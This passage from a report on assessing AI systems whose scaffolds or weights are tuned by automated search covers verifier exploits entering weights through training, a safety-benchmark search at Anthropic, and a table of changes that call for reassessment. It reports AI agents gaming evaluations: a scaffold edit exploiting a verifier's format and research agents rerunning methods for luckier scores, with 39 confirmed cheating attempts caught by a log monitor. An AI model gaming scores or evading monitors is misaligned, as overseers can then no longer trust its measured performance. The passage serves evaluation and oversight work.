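Training then makes the model's outputs in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. With changes only to the scaffold, a small Qwen model reached a best success rate of 37.4% on GAIA and 49% on a shopping task. Adding this training raised those rates to 41.7% and 54%. Both gains were measured on the tasks used for the search, so they still need a held-out test.

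The formula also shows how an exploit could enter the weights. If one run in a group of four exploits the verifier and gets a reward of 1, while the other three fail without exploiting it and get 0, the exploit gets a training weight of +1.73 and each of the other runs gets −0.58. In a *HarnessX* search that changed only the scaffold, an edit raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%, partly because some answers exploited the verifier's format. The system flagged the problem two rounds later and restricted the tool responsible. If those runs had also been used to train the model, undoing the edit would not have reversed the changes to its weights.

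Developers can also train a model to write scaffolds. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold, and reports results comparable to Meta-Harness on text classification without using a larger model to propose changes. A developer who does this trains the model with a search loop in place, which is the case the 2019 argument about learned optimizers was about.

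### A search that optimized safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a search at Anthropic that scored training methods by how much safer they made a model. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours:

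1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It writes a training program and a short paper that explains the method.
3. Monitoring models check both, and reject methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model.
4. The program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes on the leaderboard.

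The evaluator used three to five safety benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method achieved, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale ending at 1 counted as one half. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

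The gains held up on tests that the agents did not optimize. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The team then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained. Because the team had used the hidden benchmark to select those methods, the cleanest test was a separate audit, in which another model invented scenarios and talked with the trained one. The trained models did better in this audit on almost every failure. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks in the score mattered.

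The safeguards on capability were weaker than they sound. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, and the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if there had been no real change, all ten would have fallen only about once in 1,000 times, assuming independent comparisons. The comparisons are not fully independent, because some failures share a model and all use the same prompts, but a real loss is still the likelier explanation.

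The agents also tried to game the search. A monitor that read the logs afterwards confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method, though Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the search had optimized scores on the same type of audit, so the 65% does not show how the model would do on a different test.

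Such a search produces an ordinary set of weights. An assessor who examined the deployed system would find no search loop in it, and would see good results on the benchmarks that the loop had optimized for. The assessor therefore has to ask which benchmarks the developer used as scores during training, and assess the system on others.

### Which changes should trigger a new assessment

A change calls for new tests if it could alter what the model proposes, which proposals the scaffold keeps, or what those proposals can affect. The table applies this rule to common changes.

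| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including further training on the system's own runs | Everything, starting with the bare model, on benchmarks that training did not use as a score |
| New score, verifier, test cases or rule for picking winners | Attacks on the verifier, then held-out tests of the winners |
| A search budget outside the tested range, higher or lower | Held-out tests at the new budget, and capability tests if it is higher |
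| New tools, permissions, network access or places to store text | Capability tests and tests for harmful actions |
| Rewritten prompts, memory or control code | Safety tests and held-out tests inside the new scaffold |
| A new kind of task, or a new format for tasks or tool output | Held-out tests in the new form |
| A new model writing the scaffold | Safety and held-out tests on several scaffolds that it produces |

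An edit's purpose doesn't reliably show whether it affects safety. In *MemoHarness* (2026), tuning scaffolds on programming or financial tasks also happened to improve scores on StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. A new proposer model is also a reason to reassess the system, because newer models generally write better scaffolds, according to *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026). A search that found nothing worrying last year may therefore find something worrying now.

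Small edits can also add up. In one *HarnessX* search on customer-service tasks, the proposer added a written reminder to the scaffold in each of five consecutive rounds. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7%. A sixth reminder conflicted with the others, and compliance dropped to 80.7%. The acceptance check required only that each previously solved task succeed in at least one of two attempts. A task whose success rate falls from 95% to 70% still passes that check 91% of the time. An assessor should therefore compare each new version with the last fully assessed version, as well as with the one just before it.

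An assessor cannot fully assess 60 scaffolds in an afternoon. If the search runs before release, the developer can let it finish, freeze the best scaffold and assess only that one. If the scaffold rewrites itself in use, as in the puzzle games, the assessor has to test the rewriting process by starting from the approved scaffold many times, letting the agent work, and running the safety tests on the resulting scaffolds. The verifier, permissions, budget limits and logs should stay in code that the agent cannot edit.

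Repeated assessments also use up test data, because new scaffolds come to depend on earlier results from the same tasks. *RRSI* (2026) describes this problem for search tasks. To address it, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting a change only after it passes on fresh, independent data.

Each version needs more tests as the number of versions grows. Suppose an assessor requires 300 fresh tasks without a failure before stating, at 95% confidence, that a version fails less than 1% of the time. If 20 successive versions all had failure rates of 1%, the chance of wrongly approving at least one would be about 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires about 600 tasks without a failure for each version.
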